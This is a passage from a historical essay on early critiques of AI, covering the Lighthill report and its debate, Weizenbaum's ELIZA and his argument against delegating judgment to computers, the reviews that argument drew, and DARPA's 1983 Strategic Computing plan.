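A faster computer helps little. With ten choices per step, a machine a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time, because 10³ = 1,000. Knowledge helps far more, since a program that can rule out eight of the ten choices at each step finishes the 20-step search in a second.

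Lighthill was especially worried about programs that have to combine many stored facts. A program can form about 75 million groups of five from 100 facts and about 8 trillion from 1,000, so ten times the knowledge means about 110,000 times as many combinations. This is a problem for a general-purpose program, which needs some knowledge of every subject. A specialized program avoids this problem because its programmers can give it a great deal of knowledge about a small subject, including what to ignore.

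Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, whose success he attributed to its builders' careful study of how chemical structures produce particular measurements. He drew the same conclusion from chess, where programs had been less successful. The best ones played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula people had devised from their own understanding of the game. Lighthill attributed the intelligence to the programmers and credited the computer with speed, reliability and obedience.

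The hardest case for Lighthill was a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT. It took instructions in English about blocks on a simulated table top, carried them out, answered questions, and queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their faith in a unified AI. He admired it enough to add a postscript, but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about a table top. He thought the combinatorial explosion would make the same methods fail in a wider world.

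Lighthill's argument from combinatorial explosion was strong against the general programs of 1973, which either searched blindly or relied on knowledge that people typed in, though it was weaker as a forecast. He reported a consensus that nobody in the 20th century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. But combinatorial explosion alone doesn't rule out a program that discovers for itself what to ignore, and general methods that learn from data eventually overtook many specialized programs.

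### "B" for basic research

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the four comments. He thought that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behavior, whether or not animals used them or anyone could sell them. He also thought robots that dealt with the real world were scientifically useful because they exposed problems that researchers would otherwise miss. For example, nobody had realized how messy raw pictures of three-dimensional scenes are until people tried to get machines to process them.

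Sutherland also noted that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to deal with it. He didn't mind that people supplied the heuristics, because the research was about learning how to express and combine them. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith". But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, and he thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories.

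Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, identified the central question in the dispute as whether there are general principles for using heuristics that hold across many subjects. If there are, researchers in category B have something to discover. He cited one such result, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about finding the shortest path through a network. Their method estimates how far each point is from the goal, and is guaranteed to find the shortest path if the estimate is never too high. The theorem supports Sutherland's position because it holds for any problem that fits this form, although somebody who knows the problem still has to supply a good estimate, which supports Lighthill's. Needham doubted that many more such principles remained to be found.

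Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, called the missing science "Intelligence Theory". He compared a research robot to a wind tunnel. Aircraft engineers and students of bird flight share aerodynamics more than wind tunnels, he argued, and nobody would call "Building Wind-tunnels" the bridge between them. In his view, Lighthill had mistaken the test equipment for the subject. The example was well chosen for Lighthill, an expert in fluid dynamics, though Michie conceded that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive. He also objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their opinions. Agar found it ironic that Michie himself had drawn the field as a dumbbell in a 1964 report, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them.

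Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind and was Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, largely sided with Lighthill. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), he had always seen AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in this reply. But he sympathized with Sutherland's case for basic research, because abilities as different as reading bad handwriting and finding a theorem seemed to involve similar problems. He also feared that if automation developed without regard to cognitive science, it would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". No one else in the exchange worried much about what successful automation might do to people.

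### The televised debate

The BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) dates the program to June 1973.

McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill had left AI out of his classification. In his review of the report, McCarthy described AI's main scientific activity as the study of information and problem solving, independently of applications and brains. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, so a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. If he is right, AI doesn't need to be justified as a bridge between applications and brain research, just as arithmetic doesn't depend on accountancy or the psychology of counting.

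McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) quotes a Soviet computer scientist who called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI, and then asks, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists use fruit flies because they are convenient for experiments, and AI researchers could choose chess for the same reason. Lighthill thought a chess program's skill lay in its formula for scoring positions. Programmers had started with the same belief, but experiments showed that their programs usually lost because they had not examined the right moves.

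McCarthy also showed that Lighthill's example of an automatic landing system was less damaging to the case for AI than it looked. The system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's position and somebody kept the runway clear. A pilot landing on a dirt strip has to find the strip, tell it from a road, and watch for cows and potholes, and McCarthy thought a machine would need AI techniques to do this. Ordinary engineering had succeeded where people could simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Lighthill could have accepted this and replied that simplifying the surroundings is often the better plan.

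McCarthy conceded a good deal about the state of research. He complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what it teaches about intelligence. He also admitted that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed. His argument that AI had a subject worth studying succeeds, but it does not settle whether Britain should have paid for work that was going slowly.

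Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed about how long researchers should keep working on an unsolved problem. *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990) gives McCarthy's recollection of the debate, in which he pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". The BBC cut the exchange. McCarthy was writing 17 years later and gave the wrong year for the debate, but the reply he reports fits the belief in practical research that Agar found in Lighthill's papers. Other researchers kept working on turbulence, and McCarthy noted that they had since made considerable advances.

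### What happened to the money

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on particular British projects. But he told the Council that category B would lose prestige and then money. Because the Council awarded the grants, his forecast could help to cause those losses. American researchers saw this danger, and in May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers about the report.

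Accounts agree that AI research suffered after the report but differ on how much. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade. Alan Bundy, who had joined the Edinburgh researchers in 1971, makes the strongest claim. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he blames Lighthill's report for drastic cuts across the world during a period that people now call an "AI winter".

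The claim about the rest of the world is doubtful. Michie estimated that the United States was devoting at least twenty times as much effort to AI as Britain. McCarthy attributed the American shift toward short-term projects to the Mansfield Amendment, a law of the early 1970s that restricted the Defense Department to research of direct military relevance. He thought Lighthill's report had probably done little harm except to Britain's ability to compete.

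Even in Britain the report was not the only cause. Howe (2007), who later led the Edinburgh department, says in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the Council invited Lighthill's review because it had heard about quarrels among the senior staff there. He describes disputes over research aims that went back to the department's founding. Gregory had already left in 1970. In 1974 a university committee recommended continuing AI research but scrapped the existing structure. Michie got a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex.

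Williams (2024) calls the years after the report a lean time and notes that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number makes the loss look larger than it was, because Michie's unit was separate and two leading members moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year. During the same period, David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project.

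Official opinion reversed in 1982. Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote a new review with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer that recommended more staff and better facilities for Edinburgh. A meeting on knowledge-based systems that September led to an AI component in the Alvey program, a 1983 government scheme for joint projects between British companies and universities. The Edinburgh department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15.

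Howe credits the recovery to successful applications, above all expert systems. These were the programs Lighthill had recommended, narrow in scope and full of human knowledge, and in 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a good case for category A. But Alvey also funded robotics and language processing at Edinburgh, which he had placed in the failing bridge category, and AI had not split up as he predicted. McCarthy thought Alvey repeated Lighthill's mistake of planning technology while ignoring the science behind it. In 1990 McCarthy offered to bet that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s.

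## Weizenbaum: some tasks should not be given to computers

Lighthill wanted researchers to give up general-purpose programs because the programs worked badly. Joseph Weizenbaum, the main proponent of the delegation objection, started from a program that people liked too much, his own ELIZA (1966), which held typed conversations in English. People's responses to it led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which argues that some tasks should stay with people however capable machines become.

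Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin that fled to the United States when he was 13. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he worked at General Electric on automating the Bank of America's check processing before joining MIT in 1963. In ben-Aaron's interview *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), he traced his dissent to what German academics had done under Hitler and said he felt he could not sit by while MIT behaved in the same way.

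Weizenbaum was already interested in how programs fool people. In 1962 he described a program that played five-in-a-row and seemed cleverer than it was. He argued that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time, and that one could measure success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He explained the strategy so fully that any reader could have written the program, and he did the same with ELIZA.

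### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA had two parts, a general program for handling sentences and a script of keywords and rules for one kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because the therapist can adopt "the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

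Weizenbaum's paper of 1966 illustrates the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords, and finds *you*.
2. It tries the patterns listed under that keyword. One of them is any words, then *you*, then any words, then *me*. The sentence fits, so ELIZA cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
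3. It takes a reply rule that goes with the pattern: print "What makes you think I", then the third part, then "you".
4. The result is "What makes you think I hate you".

Nothing in the program represented hatred, and a nonsense word in the third position would have produced an equally fluent reply. When a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA used the one with the highest rank. *Everybody* ranked above *I* because people who say that everybody laughed at them are usually thinking of someone in particular. ELIZA could then ask who. If it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

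Weizenbaum supplied the insight about *everybody*, just as the programmers supplied the insight in the chess programs Lighthill discussed. ELIZA also avoided the difficulty that Bar-Hillel had raised about boxes and pens. It did not need to know anything about the world because the person at the keyboard supplied all the knowledge and interpretation.

### The reactions

*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him. People wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful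 delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The therapists' suggestion came from Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had written a similar program. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues proposed that hospitals short of therapists could use the method if further work showed that it helped. They estimated that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would design and run the system, which would let them treat far more people. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, describes Weizenbaum as astounded that people saw ELIZA as a foundation for such a service.

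Weizenbaum's evidence of delusion was thin. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), complains that he never documented the claim and finds his surprise a little staged, since he had built the program as a deceptive parody. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had begun DENDRAL with Feigenbaum, asked in 1976 whether ELIZA's users were confused at all. Perhaps many of them knew that they were talking to themselves and found it useful. The secretary's request fits that explanation as well as Weizenbaum's, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The episode does show that people can become involved with a program even when they know how it came about.

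### The argument of the book

*Computer Power and Human Reason* takes in clocks, the theory of computation, obsessive programmers and the Vietnam War. Its central argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer applies explicit rules to data.
2. Nobody can set a limit in advance on how intelligent such a machine might become.
3. What people understand about one another depends on how they came to know it, through having a human body, growing up in someone's care and living among others. Weizenbaum called this process socialization.
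4. A machine must acquire its knowledge in some other way, even if it learns from experience.
5. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to some human concerns.
6. Judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient involves these concerns.
7. In such tasks the grounds for a decision matter, as well as whether the decision is correct.
8. People therefore ought not to give these tasks to computers, even where the computer would reach the correct decision.

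Dreyfus had also stressed the body and human needs, but he used them to predict that AI would fail, whereas Weizenbaum accepted that it might succeed. McCarthy had once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and believed the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum called the question obscene because he thought it treated judging as a matter of having enough information.

An obvious objection to the step from the third premise to the fifth is that people also grow up differently from one another, and a judge may know little of a defendant's life. Weizenbaum himself had made the related point that even human beings never understand one another completely, in his second paper on ELIZA (reprinted with a Japanese translation in Akito 2019, *論文:コンピュータによるコンテキストの理解*). He could answer that judge and defendant still share childhood, illness and fear of death, none of which a machine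 shares. Lederberg, who disliked most of the book, thought this its one persuasive idea, and wrote that compassion and judgment need "the life-long experience of having been human".

Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum states his conclusion, which contains two arguments. The first is that computers may sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This argument supports a permanent ban. The second is that we do not now know how to make computers wise, so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This ban would last only until somebody found a way to make them wise. Weizenbaum presents the second argument as emerging from the first, but a reader can accept the second and still think the permanent ban unproved.

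He was also less neutral about what machines could do than the second premise suggests. He set no limit on their ability to solve problems, but he did set one on their ability to understand people. Sarasin quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum says that people can grasp a living truth that no standard of proof captures, and that computers cannot simulate this kind of understanding.

### Deciding and choosing

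Weizenbaum's case for the seventh premise rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. A computer decides when it applies its rules to reach a result. He refused to call this judgment because the rules and data allow only one outcome. If a doctor gives MYCIN the same answers about the same organism, it will return a certainty of 0.48 every time. A person who chooses could have done otherwise and is responsible for the choice.

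Weizenbaum found the same idea in older ways of thinking about human beings. In a passage reprinted in *more from point of inflection* (2021), he says that before modern science, these mainly defined people's obligations to one another and to nature. His example is the Jewish tradition of a contract between God and man, which makes sense only if both are free to refuse.

This is a fairly weak account of how minds work. Human brains may be as determined as programs, and a programmer can easily make a program unpredictable by adding random numbers. Weizenbaum remarked that computers can flip coins in sophisticated ways, and nobody would call that choosing. His point about responsibility for decisions is stronger. In 1972 he wrote that once people defer to a computer, "no human is any longer responsible" for its output, and so nobody has any basis for challenging it. That complaint applies whether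 or not people have free will. A prisoner who wants to contest a sentence needs someone who can give reasons for it and has the authority to change it.

### Programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum also worried about software in general. Many people build a large program over many years, each adding to what others have written, until nobody understands the whole. Its owners depend on it but are afraid to change it. He thought that systems meant only to help people analyze and decide had already "long since surpassed the understanding of their users". But he thought people could understand even a huge program if it modeled a well-established theory, as a program that calculates orbits does.

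Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on MYCIN and DENDRAL, replied that researchers knew about the problem and could do something about it. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) argued that a program becomes less dangerous when it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. MYCIN's WHY command did roughly this. He added that competent managers understand the basis for a program's decisions and stay willing to override them. Weizenbaum complained that many managers do not, and Buchanan admitted that they had given up some of their responsibility to technology.

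Lederberg thought that some problems were too hard for programs that people write out in detail, so he wanted programs to "evolve" from a starting point that people provide. He accepted that such a program might solve problems without anyone understanding how. He said that nobody should trust it just because its designers were clever, and that people would have to treat it as an experiment and test it. Buchanan's remedy depends on rules that somebody can read, so it does not work for this kind of program. Testing does, provided that people can recognize a right answer. They usually can with a chemical structure, but there is no independent check on whether a prison sentence is just.

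### Instrumental reason

Weizenbaum believed that people were ready to hand over such decisions because they had already come to think like machines. He blamed instrumental reason, in which people seek the best means to a given end without examining the end itself. The idea came from Max Horkheimer, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School of German social theorists. Weizenbaum also quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that the officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". He said that he was fighting the imperialism of instrumental reason, not reason itself.

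The University of St Andrews' summary of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his most telling example. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral opposition would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of land mines as a better way to serve the military's purpose. Because they accepted the military's goal as given, they offered it another weapon.

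He found the same habit in AI. In the magazine Partisan Review, Weizenbaum (1975) attacked a hypothesis of Herbert Simon's. Simon had said that an ant is a simple system whose path looks complicated mainly because the ground is complicated, and he suggested the same about people. Weizenbaum objected that science deliberately distorts reality in order to study it, then accepts the distortion as a complete account. The distortion itself is harmless, because every theory leaves something out. His objection therefore applies to the claim that nothing important is missing, not to Simon's experiments.

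Angus admired the book but found two gaps in this part of it. Weizenbaum describes what instrumental reason does but never explains why it prevails. Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno had explained this by arguing that a society which puts a price on everything learns to treat unlike things as equal quantities. Weizenbaum also gives no positive account of judgment. He says that people understand things in context, but he needs some way to compare contexts in order to criticize the transfer of engineering ideas to human affairs. Without such an account, his readers know that judgment is more than calculation but have little else to help them decide which tasks require it.

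### What he would not build

Weizenbaum's guidelines identified two kinds of application. The first kind, which he considered repugnant in itself, includes projects that attack life, such as a proposal to couple an animal's eyes and brain to a computer. It also includes projects that substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He rejected Colby's computer therapist for this reason, and said his objection was moral and had nothing to do with feasibility.

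The second kind of project has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum was less absolute about these. He asked for careful thought beforehand and said they should not go ahead unless they met a pressing human need that people could not readily meet another way.

Weizenbaum's example was speech recognition, which DARPA was then paying several laboratories to develop. The University of St Andrews' *And finally …* lists his objections. The machines might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy wanted to use them to control ships by voice, and others might use them to monitor telephone calls. McCarthy accused him of saying that the Defense Department paid for the research in order to eavesdrop. Weizenbaum denied this. He had written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, and had added his own opinion that governments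 and other large organizations would use the result for snooping. In support, he cited a newspaper report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the country and sorted it by computer. He argued that only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls. Citing what an institution already does is a good way to argue about side effects.

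Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum about wiretapping, but argued that machines that could take dictation might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He did not trust Weizenbaum or anyone else to tell in advance which innovations were dangerous. Buchanan thought the guidelines would rule out almost any research on energy, transportation or communication interesting enough to matter in the next century. His objection overlooks the exception for pressing needs, but that exception leaves open who decides what is pressing, and a typist and a professor might well disagree about dictation machines.

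Buchanan's more damaging criticism concerned a passage on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Weizenbaum asked why people who wanted to stop such research should have to give reasons. Buchanan replied that if scientists give no reasons for stopping or continuing research, the public and its representatives cannot make an informed decision. Weizenbaum's appeal to each scientist's "inner voice" did not reassure him either, because nobody else can hear that voice.

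Buchanan preferred Norbert Wiener's rule of giving people and computers the tasks that properly belong to each. But that rule doesn't help someone who doesn't already know which tasks those are, and Weizenbaum at least tried to identify them.

### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

McCarthy wrote the most hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book*. He reduced Weizenbaum's book to five main points, and Weizenbaum answered them one by one in April 1976.

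| What McCarthy took the book to say | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people | He had set no such limit. The book attacks the habit of tying reason to power |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | Yes, this is a main point |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life | Any system of thought impoverishes people's view if they take it to be the only legitimate one |
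| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge | McCarthy did not learn from science who his father was |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | His colleagues were often wrong and sometimes irresponsible, but not bad. The Defense Department was "on the whole bad" |

McCarthy fairly criticized Weizenbaum for being vague. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity have no need to ask how to act. McCarthy called this idea menacing because somebody would have to apply it to particular cases, and he expected a priesthood to form to do so. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the reverse, that people don't need experts to tell them right from wrong. This reply removes the need for a priesthood, but it gives conscientious people who disagree no way to settle the matter.

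Other parts of the review were weaker. McCarthy linked the book to the "new left" and to quarrels over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling someone a "pinko" in the 1950s. McCarthy also said that Weizenbaum wanted researchers to give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum could answer by quoting his own book, which says that present ignorance is a bad reason for declaring something impossible.

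In January 1977 McCarthy reviewed the book again, for Physics Today. He had dropped the first of his five points, and told readers that Weizenbaum set no limit on computers' ability to solve problems except where understanding people was required. His main charge was now that Weizenbaum thought it immoral for a scientist to adopt certain hypotheses "even tentatively". This is a serious objection, because someone who refuses not just to build a machine but to consider whether the mind is a kind of program can never find out that it isn't.

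In *Book-review complaint* (1977), the physicist Daniel Greenberger objects that the magazine let "the wolf tend the sheep" by choosing a reviewer whom the book attacked. He also argues that AI researchers start by denying that people have any attribute a computer cannot model. When someone names such an attribute, they reply that it does not exist, so no fact could count against their view. The position he describes is a dogma, but McCarthy's view that machines will one day show common sense can be tested.

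The other reviewers were less sharply divided. Benjamin Kuipers, a young AI researcher at MIT, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh accusations against AI researchers. Lederberg objected to how Weizenbaum used the Nazis. Weizenbaum feared that people who regard human beings as machines will treat them that way. Lederberg answered that the worst tyrannies, including Nazism, had believed in a special life force and claimed more than their share of it for one people or creed. He was right about Nazi ideology, but his point doesn't apply to the officials Arendt described, who needed no theory of life to stop noticing the people they affected.

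Lederberg's review exists in two versions. In the one he sent to McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976) said that people who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may result. Weizenbaum objected that one sentence could be misread, and Lederberg changed it. The later text, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, warns instead against leaving moral decisions to machines out of laziness, and adds a paragraph on psychotherapy. In September, as the Stanford reviewers prepared to publish their reviews together, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg's was deep enough to need a careful answer, which he had no time to write, so Lederberg got no reply even though he had engaged most closely with the argument.

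### A machine that cures

McCarthy's hardest question for Weizenbaum was about therapy. Both agreed that some people need psychotherapy, and McCarthy saw no reason to object to a machine that could cure them.

Weizenbaum first compared machine therapy to prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but it does serious harm to the patient and, he added, to the surgeon. Surgeons must distance themselves psychologically to cut into living flesh, and after many years some of them see everyone, including themselves, as an object. He thought a patient must never be led to see himself as an object, and feared that treatment by a computer would necessarily have that effect. He therefore denied that it could cure anyone in the full sense of the word.

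The last step of Weizenbaum's argument is the weakest. If a cure by definition excludes whatever a machine does, no evidence from patients could count against him. His claim is more interesting as a prediction that people treated by a machine will come to think of themselves as objects. Researchers could test that, and Lederberg proposed something close to it when he asked whether anyone could show that the method helped patients and justified its cost. He was skeptical, but refused to treat his skepticism as proof. The lobotomy comparison supports testing, as long as the tests measure more than the symptom, because a doctor who counts only calmer patients will miss the harm the operation did to them.

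Weizenbaum had a second argument, which McCarthy's question does not address. He said machine therapy would change how people in general think of human beings, and he believed this change would be too harmful for human culture to accept. On this view, therapy programs might help every patient and still harm society, just as cars help each driver but pollute the whole city's air. He gave no evidence of this harm and conceded that one might disagree. Lederberg compared a therapy program to a book, from which a patient can also gain insight while doing most of the work. The comparison is weaker for programs that depend on appearing to listen, for example by printing "I see", because a book gives no such impression.

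Neither argument addresses the shortage that Colby had in mind. Many of the patients he wanted to reach had no therapist, so their choice was between a program and nothing. Weizenbaum's reasons are strong objections to a program that pretends to care, and to a hospital that replaces its therapists with one, but they are much less persuasive against a program that is open about what it is and helps people who would otherwise get no help.

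The case against computer judges is stronger than the case against computers treating patients. A patient who recovers has benefited, whoever gave the treatment. The parties to a lawsuit have no independent right answer to check a verdict against, so they can only examine the reasons and appeal. A program that gives reasons to a human judge, as Buchanan wanted, would preserve that process as long as the judge weighs them.

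### The geriatric robot

Weizenbaum returned to the argument in October 1983, when he reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation*, which urged an American answer to Japan's computer project. His review in *The New York Review of Books* is partly about military money, but it also raises his objection to delegating certain tasks to computers, this time against the machines the book looks forward to.

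Feigenbaum and McCorduck described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories. Weizenbaum called it a machine for lying to old people, since it would say that it enjoyed listening. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also described a mechanical doctor, and cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and more candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, whom the patients saw as disapproving. Their third example was a newspaper that would learn what amused or angered its reader. Weizenbaum pointed out that the same data could be used to tell the police which causes angered a reader.

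The English studies were evidence against Weizenbaum, and he did not dispute them. He asked why doctors and teachers compared badly with a computer, and complained that nobody seemed interested. He wanted people to find and fix what was going wrong between doctor and patient before they brought in a machine. The computer, he wrote, "has long been a solution looking for problems". His advice is sensible where an institution can reform itself, but it offers less to a patient who would tell a terminal today what they will not tell a doctor.

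Some of Weizenbaum's review was unfair. It opens with a quotation about the computer's importance to intellectuals, removes the word "computer", and invites the reader to imagine Joseph Goebbels saying it. Weizenbaum also argued that computers cannot produce information. When a machine adds 2 and 5, nobody can tell from the answer, 7, which numbers went in, so the operation loses information. That is correct in the engineer's sense of "information", but someone who did not know the sum has still learned it.

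In December Feigenbaum and McCorduck said that the geriatric robot was an obvious joke and that they would build Weizenbaum an expert system to help him recognize jokes. He replied that even a machine invented as a joke could and would be built, and that the robot fitted naturally into the world described in the rest of their book. He thought people would accept such machines for their convenience. He also thought that facts about computers could not settle how much of their lives people should surrender, because that was a question about people.

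### Later readings

Later readers have disagreed about whether the book is out of date. Sandvig (2015), in *What I'm Reading This Week*, thought the debate it belonged to had passed, citing Weizenbaum's serious concern about computers serving as psychotherapists. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* returned to the book after OpenAI gave its chatbot a voice and the company's head of safety described an emotional conversation with it.

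Sarasin thinks Weizenbaum's warning is still timely but most of his argument is dated. Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as if all computers were large machines owned by large organizations, just as hobbyists in California were planning small, cheap ones to weaken those organizations. Sarasin also notes that Weizenbaum ignored the tedious work that computers took over, such as the sums that rooms full of clerks, most of them women, had done by hand. These are real omissions, but they don't affect Weizenbaum's argument about judges, since a court can run its sentencing program on a small machine as easily as on a large one.

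Sarasin also recalls a 1980 review by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who thought that the danger lay in the distribution of power and that appeals to scientists' consciences distracted from it. Lem had found a limit in Weizenbaum's approach, since a scientist who refuses to work on speech recognition leaves the eavesdropping agency, its budget and its other contractors in place. But Weizenbaum wanted more than private refusals. In 1983 he urged students at the big AI laboratories to look past euphemisms and see that their work would most likely end up in weapons. Such a warning can change how many people are willing to build weapons.

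The historian Zachary Loeb places Weizenbaum among other critics of technology, though he is often portrayed as a solitary heretic. Loeb draws on Weizenbaum's letters to Lewis Mumford, the American critic who had warned for decades against technologies that concentrate control. Berry likewise traces Weizenbaum's ideas to Arendt, Horkheimer and Dreyfus as well as Mumford. Weizenbaum added a working knowledge of programming and the example of his own program, which people had trusted for no good reason. Mathematicians call a problem uncomputable when no program can solve it. Berry suggests restating Weizenbaum's conclusion by extending the word to problems that a society has decided no program should solve.

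## Strategic Computing and the computer scientists who opposed it

In October 1983 Weizenbaum complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had given no reason except defense for an American answer to Japan's computer project. On October 28 DARPA issued a plan for such an answer, *Strategic Computing* (1983), and justified it mainly by defense. The plan proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence for the armed forces. Most computer scientists welcomed the money. The main opposition came from a group in California that had started meeting two years earlier out of fear of nuclear war.

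### What DARPA proposed

DARPA's planners began with a weakness of existing computers, which could handle only what their programmers had foreseen. In a recent conflict, they wrote, one side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same model, sent its planes in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could change the program, so programmers at home took several days to recreate the situation, write and test a correction, and fly it out.

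DARPA hoped that AI would make computers more adaptable, and expected a great deal from expert systems, because people can read their rules and change them quickly. The agency arranged the work in five layers, each depending on the ones before it:

1. *Infrastructure*: computer networks, research machines, and services that would make experimental chips quickly.
2. *Microelectronics*: chips of silicon and of gallium arsenide, which uses little power and resists radiation.
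3. *Computer architecture*: machines with many processors working at once.
4. *Intelligent functions*: vision, speech, everyday language, navigation and expert systems.
5. *Military applications*: one for each of the three main services.

The Army would get a vehicle that could navigate by itself, and the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help pilots who had too much information to absorb. The Navy's battle management system for aircraft carrier groups would forecast events, propose and compare courses of action, and explain its reasoning. DARPA expected these demanding applications to "pull" research forward in the other four layers.

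The planners also envisioned future vehicles that would carry out reconnaissance and attack missions without human control. On defense against nuclear missiles, they wrote that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" because there would be so little time to react. They warned in the next sentence that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Missile defense was not one of the three applications, but the passage summarized the fears of the program's opponents well.

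The plan's most striking pages were about military applications, but these accounted for only $48 million, about a sixth, of the $295 million DARPA planned to spend from 1984 to 1986. Most of the rest was for general computing research and the equipment it needed.

### How DARPA sold the program

Two men at DARPA wanted the program for different reasons. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed researchers could achieve machine intelligence by improving chips, computers and programs together. He did not want to promise particular products, because nobody can know where research will lead. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on products that generals and members of Congress could picture.

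Cooper's approach had the practical advantage of giving researchers a target and taxpayers something to check. But Roland and Shiman point out that the vehicle's designers had to start work before the technology they needed existed. They could count on the research arriving on time only if it was unambitious, and otherwise they would have to use parts already on the market.

Fear of Japan was the most effective argument in Congress. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable", and a senior committee aide urged Cooper to ask for substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind in AI and heading in the wrong direction, but Cooper used the argument anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he said later. Congress approved the program that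 December.

Computer scientists were easier to persuade because Strategic Computing brought new money and took nothing from existing projects. Many doubted that DARPA could meet its goals, but they seemed to regard that as DARPA's problem. A participant at a 1985 conference said the program was already a success: "We've got the money." In the first year, universities received about 43 percent of the $49.1 million budget.

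### A mailing list at Xerox PARC

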